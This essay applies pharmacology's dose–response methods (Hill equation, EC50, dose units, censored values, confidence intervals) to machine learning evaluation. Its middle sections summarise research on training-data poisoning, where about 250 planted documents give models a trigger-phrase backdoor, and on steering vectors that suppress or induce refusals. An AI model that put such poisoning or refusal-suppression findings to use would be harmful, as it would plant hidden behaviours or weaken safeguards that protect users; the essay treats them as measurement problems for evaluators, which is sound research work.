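# What machine learning evaluation can learn from dose–response modelling in pharmacology

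## What is a dose–response curve, and where does machine learning draw one?

A dose–response curve is a graph of how strongly something responds to different amounts of a treatment. The horizontal axis shows the dose, which the experimenter varies, and the vertical axis shows the response, which the experimenter measures. Pharmacologists use these curves to find how much of a drug produces the intended effect, and toxicologists use them to find how much of a chemical causes harm. Typically, the response stays near a floor at low doses, rises through a middle range and levels off at a ceiling, so the curve looks like a stretched S.

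Researchers in machine learning now draw graphs of the same kind. They shift a language model's internal state by increasing amounts in one direction and count how often its behaviour changes, or they add increasing numbers of corrupted documents to its training data and count how often it misbehaves. Some also borrow pharmacology's vocabulary. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how many rules a language model can apply at once, models its central measure on the pharmacologist's effective dose, and Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fits the standard pharmacological curve to language models. The arithmetic is the same in both fields, but the quantity on the horizontal axis differs, and how much of pharmacologists' practice carries over depends on both.

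### Origins in blood, muscle and poison

In 1910 the British physiologist Archibald Vivian Hill gave a talk to the Physiological Society on how haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, binds oxygen (Aronson, 2019, *When I Use a Word . . . A V Hill and concentration-effect curves*). Hill's equation gives the fraction of haemoglobin bound at each oxygen concentration. Its exponent originally stood for the number of binding sites on one molecule. The relationship was already implicit in Hill's 1909 paper on nicotine and curare, and Colquhoun (2006), in *The quantitative analysis of drug-receptor interactions*, dates the start of pharmacology as a quantitative science to that paper.

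Alfred Joseph Clark applied the equation to drug effects. In 1926 he published a study of how acetylcholine, a chemical that makes muscle contract, acts on the abdominal muscle of frogs. *Two Routes to the Same Equation* describes the results as following a simple hyperbola, which rises steeply and then flattens. Clark proposed that the drug binds to receptors in the tissue and that its effect is proportional to the share of receptors occupied.

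The proportionality did not hold up. Many steps lie between a bound receptor and a contracting muscle, and *The Hill equation and the origin of quantitative pharmacology* (Gesztelyi, Zsuga and colleagues, 2012) notes that the early theory often conflicted with experiment. Pharmacologists kept the equation but gave up most of its physical meaning. When they fit it to effects today, they treat its parameters as a description of the curve's geometry. Hill's equation can therefore also be fitted to the behaviour of a language model, which has no receptors. However, a good fit, whether to a muscle or a model, is weak evidence about what happens inside.

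A separate line of work began with toxicologists trying to estimate the minimal toxic dose, the smallest that does harm. That estimate depends on the most sensitive animal in the batch, so it tends to fall as batches grow. J. W. Trevan proposed estimating the middle of the group's response instead, and introduced the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* (Calabrese, 2016) traces how Chester Bliss and John Gaddum spread the approach through biology and how David Finney built on it with probit analysis, which fits a cumulative normal curve to the share of cases that respond at each dose. The rival logistic method gives very similar curves and connects directly to Hill's equation.

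### The four-parameter logistic

The modern form of Hill's equation has four parameters. Pharmacologists call it the four-parameter logistic, or 4PL, and according to the Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a handbook chapter for laboratories that screen candidate drugs, it is the equation they most often fit to test-tube data. For a dose x and a response y it reads:

y = bottom + (top − bottom) / (1 + (EC50/x)^h)

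Bottom is the response at dose zero. As x shrinks, EC50/x grows without limit, the fraction vanishes and only the floor remains. Top is the ceiling that a rising curve approaches at very large doses. The curve never quite arrives there, so, as GraphPad's *How can I determine an EC90* points out, no dose is an EC100. (GraphPad makes Prism, a curve-fitting program.)

EC50 is the dose that gives half of the effect. When x equals EC50, the ratio in the brackets is 1, so the response is halfway between bottom and top. This midpoint need not be a response of 0.5, so pharmacologists distinguish the relative EC50, the dose that gives the midpoint, from the absolute EC50, the dose that gives a response of 0.5. For a drug that inhibits something, they usually write IC50.

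The exponent h, called the Hill slope, sets how steeply the response changes around the EC50. As the dose grows, the curve rises from bottom to top if h is positive and falls if h is negative.

The EC50 gives the curve's position along the dose axis and measures the treatment's potency (how little of it one needs), while the top is the height of the plateau and measures efficacy (how large an effect the treatment can produce).

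Suppose, as an invented example, that a language model shows some behaviour in 5% of its answers without intervention and in at most 85% however strong the intervention, with an EC50 of 2 and a Hill slope of 1.5. At dose 1 the term in brackets is 2^1.5, or about 2.83, so the response is 0.05 + 0.80/3.83, or about 0.26. The same sum at other doses gives:

| Dose | Response | Gain over the previous dose |
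|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The gains are symmetric around the EC50 when the dose doubles at each step. Halving the dose from 2 lowers the response by as much as doubling it raises it. Steps of one unit would not show this symmetry, which is one reason to plot dose on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance. Because (EC50/x)^h equals e raised to the power −h(ln x − ln EC50), the 4PL is an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithm of the dose. On that axis, changing the EC50 shifts the curve sideways without altering its shape, and the slope at the midpoint is h(top − bottom)/4 per unit of ln x.

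Whether a dose–response curve looks S-shaped depends partly on the axis. With a Hill slope of 1, response plotted against dose on a linear axis is Clark's hyperbola, which is not S-shaped. Gesztelyi and colleagues show that the curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis at any Hill slope, but that on a linear axis the S is conspicuous only when the slope is large. A reader who compares an S on a linear axis with an S on a logarithmic axis is comparing different functions.

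A logarithmic axis has no place for zero. The untreated control is often the best evidence for where the bottom of the curve lies, so discarding it would be a mistake. Much software adds a small number such as 0.01 to the dose. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) describes the R package *drc*, which leaves the zero unchanged because the formula gives a value there, the bottom of the curve.

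### From half the effect to any fraction of it

Once a researcher has the EC50 and the Hill slope, the dose for any other fraction of the effect follows. Let F be the fraction of the way from bottom to top. Then

F = 1 / (1 + (EC50/x)^h), so (EC50/x)^h = (1 − F)/F,

and solving for the dose gives

EC_F = EC50 × (F/(1 − F))^(1/h).

For F = 0.9 the ratio F/(1 − F) is 9, and for F = 0.1 it is 1/9. Dividing EC90 by EC10 cancels the EC50 and leaves 81^(1/h). The main part of the rise therefore spans an 81-fold range of doses when the Hill slope is 1, a 9-fold range when it is 2, and a more than 6,000-fold range when it is 0.5. In the invented example, EC10 is about 0.46 and EC90 is about 8.7, a 19-fold range.

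This 81-fold range means that a receptor with a single binding site responds only weakly to small changes in concentration. *On the Rational Design of Cooperative Receptors* reports that this insensitivity has been nicknamed the "tyranny of the Langmuir isotherm" (Irving Langmuir derived the same hyperbola for gases settling on surfaces). A narrow sweep of doses can also hide the curve's S shape. If an experimenter varies the dose fivefold around the EC50 of a curve with slope 1, the effect rises from about 31% to 69% of its range, and the plot looks like a straight line.

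Pharmacologists have a reason to expect a slope of 1. GraphPad explains that if each step between the drug and the effect is a simple binding reaction at one site, the whole chain also has a slope of 1, however many steps it has. If the output of one hyperbola, z = x/(x + K), is the input to another, z/(z + L), the result is x/((1 + L)x + KL), which is also a hyperbola but has a different ceiling and midpoint. GraphPad therefore advises users with few data points and a standard system to fix the slope at 1 and estimate the rest. Nobody has a similar argument for the layers of a neural network. Fixing the slope, h, at 1 for a language model is an assumption made purely for convenience, and it will distort every EC value other than the EC50, and often the EC50 too.

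### Graded and quantal responses

A graded response is an amount, such as the force of a muscle's contraction, the weight of a plant, or the average score a grader gives a set of answers. A quantal response is an event that either happens or does not, and the curve shows the share of cases in which it happens. The median dose for a quantal response is called the ED50, or the LD50 if the event is death. *Development of a dose-response model for porcine cysticercosis* gives a typical quantal example, where the dose is the number of tapeworm eggs and the response is whether the pig becomes infected.

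Much of what machine learning reports as a percentage is quantal, meaning that each case gives a yes-or-no response. Benchmark accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, even though it looks like a continuous quantity. When fitting curves, Ritz and colleagues model continuous responses with the normal distribution and yes-or-no responses with the binomial. A binomial fit gives more weight to a percentage based on a thousand cases than to one based on ten, because the larger sample makes the percentage much less noisy.

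If the event never happens at dose zero and always happens at very high doses, bottom is 0 and top is 1. Writing p for the probability of the event, the 4PL then rearranges to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = h × ln x − h × ln ED50.

This is logistic regression with log dose as the predictor. The coefficient on log dose is the Hill slope, and the ED50 is exp(−intercept / coefficient). This equivalence fails when the floor is not 0 or the ceiling is not 1. In the invented example, with plateaus at 0.05 and 0.85, ordinary logistic regression would force the curve towards 0 and 1 and get both the slope and the midpoint wrong.

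The Hill slope also means something different in graded and quantal curves. In a graded curve it describes how one muscle or one culture responds as the dose rises. For quantal data, toxicologists traditionally assume that each animal has a tolerance, a threshold dose above which it succumbs. The curve then shows how tolerances vary across the population, and it is steep when the animals have similar tolerances. With a slope of 1, the middle 80% of tolerances span an 81-fold range of doses. Not everyone accepted this assumption. Calabrese recounts an argument from C. W. Emmens that, without fixed tolerances, the laws of chance would favour the logistic curve over the probit.

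Machine learning can examine this old question more directly than toxicology could. Toxicologists couldn't observe an animal's tolerance because each animal can die only once, but a researcher can run the same prompt at every dose. If the model always picks its most probable next word (greedy decoding), a prompt gives the same answer each time at a given dose, so the researcher can find its threshold, if it has one. If the model samples its words at random, the same prompt at the same dose can produce different outcomes, so part of the curve's gradual rise comes from chance within a prompt rather than variation between prompts.

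### Activation steering

Activation steering is the machine learning technique that most resembles giving a drug. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called its activations. To build a steering vector v, researchers typically run the model on text that displays some trait and on text that does not, average the activations at a chosen layer for each set, and subtract the second average from the first. As the model generates new text, they add a multiple of v to the activations h, giving h + αv, without changing the model's weights. The multiplier α is the steering strength and corresponds to the dose. At α = 0 the model runs as usual, which provides a control, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

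In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, the probability of the target concept rises with α along an S-shaped curve. They then steered eleven real models towards traits such as joy, evil and depression, sampled completions at each strength, and had another language model judge whether each completion showed the trait, which is a quantal response. The measured curves were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions included ranges of α in which the steered model produced strings of punctuation.

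They also measured a side effect as a graded response, using cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0, rose in both directions and levelled off at large strengths. Plotting such a side effect against the wanted effect, with α varying along the curve but not shown on either axis, gives what machine learning researchers call a tradeoff curve.

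Unlike a drug's dose, the steering strength α can be negative. The unsteered model may sit partway up the S, with room to move either way, whereas an untreated tissue sits at the bottom of the 4PL by definition. A model that already shows a trait half the time might have its midpoint at α = 0, which a logarithmic axis cannot display. The S that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived is a logistic curve in a transformed version of α, not in its logarithm, and they plot it on a linear axis running through zero. The 4PL can still be used for positive strengths, but only as an empirical description, justified by how well it fits the data.

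A plateau at the top of a steering curve also needs careful interpretation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at very large steering strengths, the output of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, stops depending on the prompt. The plateau may therefore describe a model that no longer responds to its prompt, and a pharmacologist would hesitate to call that a drug's maximal effect.

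The unit of dose also varies between experiments. A milligram is the same in every laboratory, but α multiplies a vector v whose length depends on how the researcher built it, and the result is added to activations whose size depends on the model. Pinto's fitted midpoints in ordinary chat were 4.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 2,320 for Gemma 3 12B, but this gap is not evidence that one model is hundreds of times more sensitive than the other. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales v to length one, which removes differences in vector length but not in activation size.

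Which variable to treat as the dose is also an open question. In one steering method, the number of steered layers made a better dose than the scaling factor. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that adding steered layers one by one shifted the model's internal representations smoothly, whereas the scaling factor acted on them almost like an on/off switch.

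Responses to steering also vary a good deal from prompt to prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises earlier findings that steering which works on average can have no effect on some inputs and backfire on others. An input where steering backfires has no tolerance in the toxicologist's sense, and a smooth average curve does not reveal such inputs.

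### What plays the dose

Steering is one of several settings in which machine learning produces curves of this kind.

| Dose | Response | What differs between two doses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength | Share of answers that show a behaviour | The push on the activations |
| Size of an adversarial perturbation | Share of inputs the model still gets right | How far an attacker may alter each input |
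| Number of poisoned documents | Share of test prompts that set off a planted behaviour | The training data, and so the trained model |
| Number of attempts | Share of items with at least one success | How many tries each item gets |
| Task length | Share of tasks an AI agent completes | The tasks themselves |

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that an attacker designs to make a model fail. The dose is the size of the change permitted. Accuracy falls as the dose grows, so the midpoint of the curve corresponds to an IC50. The midpoint depends partly on the attacker's skill, because a better search finds a more damaging change of the same size.

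Poisoned documents are texts that someone plants in the training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. Each dose requires its own training run. Testing one poisoned model on a thousand prompts measures that model precisely, but it is still one model at one dose. The Assay Guidance Manual gives a similar warning that replicate wells on a laboratory plate are often correlated and do not count as true replication.

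In the simplest case, the shape of the curve for attempts follows from probability alone. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, this chance passes one half at 69 tries. Infection researchers use the same formula, called the exponential model, for the case in which every egg or bacterium has its own small chance of starting an infection. This is not a Hill curve, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes about a 22-fold increase in tries, whatever p is. Combining items that differ in p widens that range.

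Ritz and colleagues define a dose as a "pre-specified amount" of some stress, and every quantity in the table except task length fits that definition because the experimenter chooses the amount and applies it. These four quantities are treatments. An experimenter can change the dose while keeping the prompt, image, training set or test item and everything else the same, so the curve supports a claim about what would happen if someone increased the dose. Task length is a difficulty, a property by which evaluators order different tasks rather than an amount they apply to the same task. It is usually the time a skilled person would need.

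An evaluator can fit a logistic curve to an agent's success against log task length and calculate the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, with the same algebra that gives an ED50. But longer tasks may also involve unfamiliar software, vaguer instructions or a different subject, and any of these could be why the agent fails. A regression on length alone doesn't separate their effects from the effect of length. The curve therefore describes one agent on one collection of tasks, and a different collection with the same lengths could give the same agent a different curve.

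Careful design can sometimes turn a difficulty into a treatment. Naturally occurring long prompts differ from short ones in many ways, but an experimenter can also take one task and add rules to it. *Instruction Capacity* takes a similar approach. It holds the other kinds of load at their smallest values and measures the number of rules at which the probability of a correct replacement falls to a chosen level. One could try the same with task length by chaining copies of a short task together. The resulting curve would have a real dose on its axis, but that dose would be repetition, which is only a small part of what makes a long job hard.

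## What must be settled before an EC50 can be reported?

Curve-fitting software can often produce an EC50 from a few points that contain almost no information about it. Whether the EC50 is meaningful depends on the unit of dose, the doses tested, and the responses counted as 0% and 100% of the effect, all of which the experimenter chooses beforehand. The experimenter must then decide whether to report an EC50 at all. Pharmacologists have written rules for most of these choices.

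### The unit of dose

A doctor can prescribe a drug in milligrams or in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If a heavy patient and a light one respond alike to the same number of milligrams per kilogram, their dose–response curves coincide when the dose is plotted in that unit but not when it is plotted in milligrams. The doctor could then use one patient's dose for the other only if it were expressed in milligrams per kilogram.

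The raw steering strength α has the same drawback as plain milligrams. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports it relative to the size of the activations:

η = |α| × m / r

Here m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered model's activations at the same layer. An η of 0.2 means the steering vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a finer version that scales the vector to each token's own activation, much as a doctor might set a dose by each patient's weight instead of the ward's average.

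Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, showed how a raw coefficient can mislead. They steered Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, towards concepts such as Paris. With the same raw coefficient in every model, the effect grew steadily with model size, so larger models seemed easier to steer. But one unit of the coefficient ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' size, in no consistent order. When they scaled the coefficient to activation size, and chose the layer and strength using concepts they did not test on, the trend was no longer significant (slope 0.31 per doubling of model size, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.73).

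Wu and colleagues had also changed the measure of the effect, from the probability of a single target word to a contrast between target and control words. With the contrast, the trend was no longer significant even in raw units at a fixed layer and strength (slope 0.22, interval −0.02 to 0.62). They conclude that correcting any one of the unit, the measure or the operating point removes the trend. An interval that only just includes zero is weak support for that conclusion, and the scaled result is still compatible with a moderate rise. The finding that equal coefficients were unequal doses does not depend on significance tests.

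Even after scaling, the same strength doesn't suit every model. Raj still had to select the layer and strength separately for each model, and Pinto found that scaling by activation size reduces the differences between models' midpoints but does not eliminate them.

Data poisoning allows a cleaner comparison of two units of dose, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data. The share has been the usual choice. For example, the data form used for *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) has a field for the amount of poisoned data "reported as percentage". Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared the two units in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through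 the training data. Larger models also received more clean data, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The response was the rise in perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) when the trigger appeared, and a rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, which had 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model would therefore look about 22 times as sensitive as the smallest if dose were measured as a share of training tokens, even though the curves nearly coincide when dose is measured as the number of documents.

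The three doses are widely spaced, so the count at which the attack starts to work is known only to lie between 100 and 250. It could differ by up to 2.5-fold between model sizes without showing up in the final results. That is small compared with a 22-fold difference in share, and the attack also took hold at similar stages of training across sizes, which makes a large hidden difference less likely. The count also doesn't fully describe the dose. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues packed more of the poisoned documents into each training batch, and the attack then needed more of them to work. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data for the attack to succeed.

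One reasonable way to choose a unit is to check whether curves from different models line up when plotted in it. By that test, the count is the better unit here. An attacker also controls the count, since someone who plants documents on the web does not know how much clean data a developer will add.

### The range and spacing of doses

To find the dose that produces half of the effect, the experimenter has to measure enough of the curve to know the full effect. In *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation*, Sebaugh (2011) recommends using the relative EC50 only when at least two doses lie beyond the lower bend of the curve and at least two beyond the upper bend. The bends are where the curve leaves one plateau and where it levels off at the other.

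One way to locate the bends is to find where the slope changes fastest on a logarithmic dose axis. For the 4PL, these points are about 21% and 79% of the way from bottom to top. On the invented steering curve (bottom 0.05, top 0.85, EC50 2, Hill slope 1.5), they fall at doses of about 0.83 and 4.8. The six doses in the earlier table, from 0.5 to 16, include two above the upper bend but only one below the lower bend, so they fail Sebaugh's rule. Adding a dose at 0.25 would satisfy it. In an ordinary steering experiment, the untreated model at dose zero gives the bottom plateau, so the missing low dose matters less than a missing high one would.

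A lower Hill slope requires a wider range of doses. The bends are about 14-fold apart when the slope is 1, and less than 4-fold apart when it is 2. Pharmacologists usually multiply the dose by a constant factor, which spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic axis. Machine learning researchers often add a constant instead. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, for example, sweeps its relative strength from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Five of the ten nonzero doses lie above 0.5, within a single doubling, but none lies between 0.1 and 0.2, which is also a doubling. If a behaviour switches on at 0.15, most of the doses fall on the top plateau.

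Pinto is unusual in applying a written rule to steering. The rule allows a fit only with at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Pinto steered models both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools, and required the doses to pass in both settings. An earlier project had 25 sets of doses that covered both settings, and one passed. For the new experiments, Pinto first ran a pilot in chat to find where the response changed, then placed the doses around that region. The rule is still looser than Sebaugh's, because a fourfold range includes both bends only if the Hill slope is about 1.9 or more.

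The doses must also be placed where the response changes, as one near miss in that audit shows. In an experiment that used steering to suppress refusals, Llama 3.1 8B was tested at five chat doses and four agent doses. The response was 0.72 at dose 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32. The whole transition lay between 4 and 8, where no doses were tested. A fifth agent dose of 64 would have satisfied the rule but given no information about the midpoint.

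*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size and raising the size until accuracy collapses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so the classifier's accuracy must fall at least to the level of random guessing. If an evaluator measures a higher accuracy at that size, the attack is faulty, and the high accuracies at smaller perturbations are suspect too. The high end of the curve thus serves as a positive control, a treatment whose effect the experimenter already knows.

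Many robustness results gave only one point on this curve. RobustBench, a leaderboard that began in 2020, ranked image classifiers by their accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. This gives every classifier the same test but doesn't show the midpoint, and two classifiers with equal accuracy at that size may have quite different midpoints.

The advice to continue until collapse needs adjusting for steering, because reducing a language model to gibberish hides the effect under study, whereas a classifier's collapse on perturbed images is itself that effect. Pinto gives an example with OLMo 2 7B, where steering was supposed to induce refusals. In the agent setting, the response reached 99.5% at dose 30 but was about zero at dose 43, where only 1% of the outputs were coherent. The fitted curve therefore fell with dose, and its midpoint of 37.1 lay within the collapse. The fitted midpoints implied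 that the agent needed a dose 20.4 units higher than the chat model did, although its measured response first crossed 50% at a dose 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded the case from the conclusions.

A steering sweep should go high enough for the response to plateau, and the experimenter should measure coherence at every dose to check that the model still works at the plateau. If the model breaks down before the response levels off, the top of the curve cannot be observed and a relative EC50 cannot be estimated reliably.

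### What counts as 0% and 100%

For a relative EC50, 0% and 100% are the plateaus of the fitted curve, while for an absolute EC50 they are the responses of outside controls, such as an untreated sample and one in which a standard drug has had its full effect.

On the invented curve, the relative EC50 is 2, where the response is 0.45. A response of 0.5 lies 0.45/0.80, or 0.5625, of the way from bottom to top, so the formula for EC_F gives

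absolute EC50 = 2 × (0.5625/0.4375)^(1/1.5) ≈ 2.36.

The two values are close because this curve's plateaus are nearly symmetric around 0.5. They separate when the treatment has a lower ceiling. The table changes only the top of the curve:

| Top | Relative EC50 | Dose for a response of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2.36 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 4.16 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 8.65 |
| 0.45 | 2 | none |

Pharmacologists disagree about whether the absolute value in the last column is worth reporting. GraphPad's *50% of what?* cites and endorses the view of the international committee on receptor nomenclature that the absolute IC50 is not a useful concept, because it does not measure a drug's potency. The table supports this view. The absolute value more than triples between the first row and the third because efficacy changed, although the curve did not move along the dose axis.

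Cancer researchers nevertheless use the absolute value, which they call the GI50 when they measure how a drug slows cell growth. Nevozhay (2014), in *Cheburator Software for Automatically Calculating Drug Inhibitory Concentrations*, notes that even very potent cell-killing compounds rarely stop all growth. A relative IC50 does not show how much drug halves the growth of a tumour, and it can be low for a drug that hardly works. The relative EC50 in the last row of the table has the same defect. It is as good as any other, even though the treatment never produces the behaviour in half of the answers.

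The objection to the absolute value is sound if the purpose is to measure potency. But if the 50% level matters in itself, as when an evaluator wants to know when an attack works more often than it fails, the absolute value is the right one. Otherwise the relative EC50 is better, provided that the top is reported with it. Because the two kinds often go by the same name, a paper also has to state which it reports. The US Environmental Protection Agency adds to the confusion in its work on hormone-disrupting chemicals by calling the absolute value the IC50 and the relative one the EC50.

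Sebaugh bases the choice between the relative and absolute EC50 on the quality of the controls. The relative EC50 must be used if there is no stable 100% control, or if the 50% level that the controls define could be off by more than 5%. With good controls, the absolute EC50 may be more accurate and need less data. Campbell, Dymshitz and colleagues (2012), in *Data Standardization for Results Management*, leave the choice to scientists but ask them to use the same one throughout an assay. They discourage the absolute IC50 for drugs that block a receptor's response, because a partial blocker can produce a complete curve without reaching 50% inhibition.

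A laboratory puts a response y on the scale of the controls by computing 100 × (y − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the control values. Any error in a control therefore affects every point on the curve, and GraphPad suggests measuring controls more often than other samples. It also warns against the common mistake of rescaling the data to run from 0 to 100 and then letting the program fit plateaus at other values.

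In a steering experiment, the 0% control is the model at α = 0, but 0% can be defined in two ways. If it means that no answer shows the behaviour, the 50% level is a response of 0.5. If it means the untreated model's rate of 5%, the 50% level becomes 0.525 and the absolute EC50 on the invented curve rises from 2.36 to 2.58. The 100% control is harder to choose. A natural candidate is the same model explicitly instructed to show the trait, which would serve as the equivalent of the standard drug.

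Another candidate is a score of 100%, but this is safe only if the grader can give that score. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) steered several models along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. It counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught only 57.5% of the real ones. Suppose the classifier misses the same fraction at every dose and never counts another response as a refusal. Then a model that refused everything would score 57.5%, and a score of 50% would mean a true refusal rate of 87%. An absolute EC50 from such scores would be far too high. The relative EC50 would be unaffected, because multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the halfway dose.

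This is a good reason to prefer relative values when the grader is a model or classifier that makes mistakes. The protection no longer holds if the grader's error rate changes with the dose, as it might if stronger steering produces oddly worded refusals. An evaluator can check for this by having people label a sample of answers from several doses.

### When to leave the number out

The Assay Guidance Manual states that a reported IC50 should lie between the lowest and highest doses tested. Otherwise the laboratory should omit the value or flag it as an extrapolation, and should write any value it does give as "<Xmin" (below the lowest dose) or ">Xmax" (above the highest). Statisticians call such a value censored because the experimenter knows only which side of a limit the true value lies on. Sebaugh is stricter about absolute EC50s, asking for two doses with predicted responses below 50%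 and two with predicted responses above it.

With one tested dose below the EC50 and one above it, one can estimate the EC50 by interpolation, without fitting a curve. Nevozhay gives the example of a drug that inhibits growth by 25% at 10 micrograms per millilitre and by 65% at 100. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at about 42 micrograms per millilitre on a logarithmic dose axis and at about 66 on a linear one. When doses are this far apart, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of axis. Nevozhay's program does not interpolate if either neighbouring point reads 0% or 100%, because a point on a plateau does not show where the plateau began. That rule would have rejected Pinto's near miss, which had a response of zero at dose 8.

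If the doses do not reach a plateau, an experimenter can fix the plateau at an assumed value and fit the other parameters. The Assay Guidance Manual gives an example from a binding assay, in which the test compound displaces another molecule from a receptor. The data did not show the top of the curve, and the free fit put it at 128%, which would mean more binding than in the control with no test compound. Fixing the top at 100% cut the fitting error from 57.5% to 21.6% of the IC50, and the IC50 more than doubled. An increase is expected because fixing the top lowers the halfway level, from 64% to 50% if the bottom is near zero, and a shallow falling curve reaches that lower level only at a much higher dose.

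The smaller error came from assuming, without new data, that binding at doses lower than any in the experiment would level off exactly where the control does. That assumption is well founded in a binding assay, because the control is the assay without the compound. GraphPad discusses the opposite case, where the unseen plateau is at the high-dose end. Fixing that plateau at the control value assumes that a larger dose would eventually have the full effect, which cannot be checked against the data.

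Steering experiments that stop too early are in this second position. Suppose an experimenter measures the invented curve without error, but only at doses 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and assumes that the behaviour would eventually appear in every answer. With the top fixed at 1, the 4PL passes within half a percentage point of every measurement, but gives an EC50 of about 2.5 instead of 2. The error can't be detected from the quality of the fit, and a confidence interval calculated with the top fixed wouldn't account for it either. Under the Manual's rule, the experimenter would report ">2", because 2.5 is above the highest dose tested. Even that bound on the relative EC50 would depend on the assumed top, since the true midpoint is exactly 2.

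Anis, Emam and colleagues (2026) apply the reporting rule in *Comparative evaluation of green-synthesized CeO2-rich and multi-rare-earth-containing oxide-rich nanoparticles*. They tested two kinds of particle at 50, 100 and 200 micrograms per millilitre in a set of chemical assays. In several assays the cerium oxide particles did not produce a 50% response, so the paper reports "not reached within the tested range", although the software could have calculated a number. Where the response did not rise steadily with dose, it reports "not determined". The IC50s that the paper does report have less support than they seem to. With three doses, there cannot be two on each side of 50%. The fits also fixed both plateaus and set the Hill slope at 1, so the IC50 was the only parameter estimated from the data. Campbell and colleagues advise against such constraints without a statistician's support.

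*Structure-Affinity Correlations and Separable Optical Activity in Carbon Nanotube Protein Coronas* (Miller, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) reports an EC50 above the tested range as a lower bound and does not fit a curve where there was no significant response. However, its cut-off for a point estimate is 1.4 micromolar and the highest concentration tested was 1 micromolar, so a few of the point estimates could be mild extrapolations.

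Censored values cause a second problem when calculating averages. For each feature, Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest steering coefficient, up to 20, that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. If no coefficient did, they recorded the feature's value as above the maximum, as the Manual recommends. The share of such features ranged from none to 46%, depending on the model and layer. However, the reported means and medians leave these features out.

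In Gemma 2 9B, the mean coefficient needed for steering was 4.25 at layer 20, where 3% of the features failed, and 4.83 at layer 36, where 46% failed. The mean is only about 14% higher at layer 36, but it leaves out the failed features, which would need a coefficient above 20 if they work at all. The median can include them. At layer 36, 54 of 100 features succeeded, with a median coefficient of 5. If the other 46 are counted as higher than any of these, the median of all 100 falls among the five largest successful values. This requires no extrapolation as long as fewer than half of the values are censored. Evaluators could summarise 50% time horizons in the same way when some agents' horizons are longer than the longest task in the test.

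## How should the uncertainty of a fitted curve be shown?

Two careful experimenters who measure the same curve will get different EC50s, because each works with a limited sample of cells, animals or prompts. An interval shows how much the estimate could plausibly vary from sample to sample. The three usual ways of calculating an interval agree when data are plentiful but can disagree badly when data are scarce. All three also depend on the number of independent measurements, which is easy to overestimate in a machine learning evaluation.

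### Three intervals for an EC50

The simplest interval for a fitted parameter extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate (1.96 in large samples, more in small ones). To get the standard error, a fitting program finds the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the data, then calculates how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from those values. The faster it worsens, the smaller the standard error. Because the interval is symmetric, it assumes that the data rule out values above the estimated EC50 as quickly as values below it.

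Profile likelihood does not make that assumption. For each of a range of trial EC50 values, the program holds the EC50 fixed, refits the bottom, top and Hill slope, and records how far the log-likelihood (a measure of how probable the data are under the curve) falls below its maximum. The 95% interval contains every EC50 for which the fall is less than about 1.92. Because the other parameters are refitted each time, the interval allows for the EC50 and the top both being higher than their best-fit values.

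The bootstrap uses simulation instead. It draws a new data set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so that some observations appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the curve, records the EC50 and repeats the process a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting EC50s form the interval. Some resampled data sets will show no plateau and give an absurd EC50 or none. Deleting these would make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that leaving out censored values biases a mean. It is safer to count their EC50s as lying beyond the tested range.

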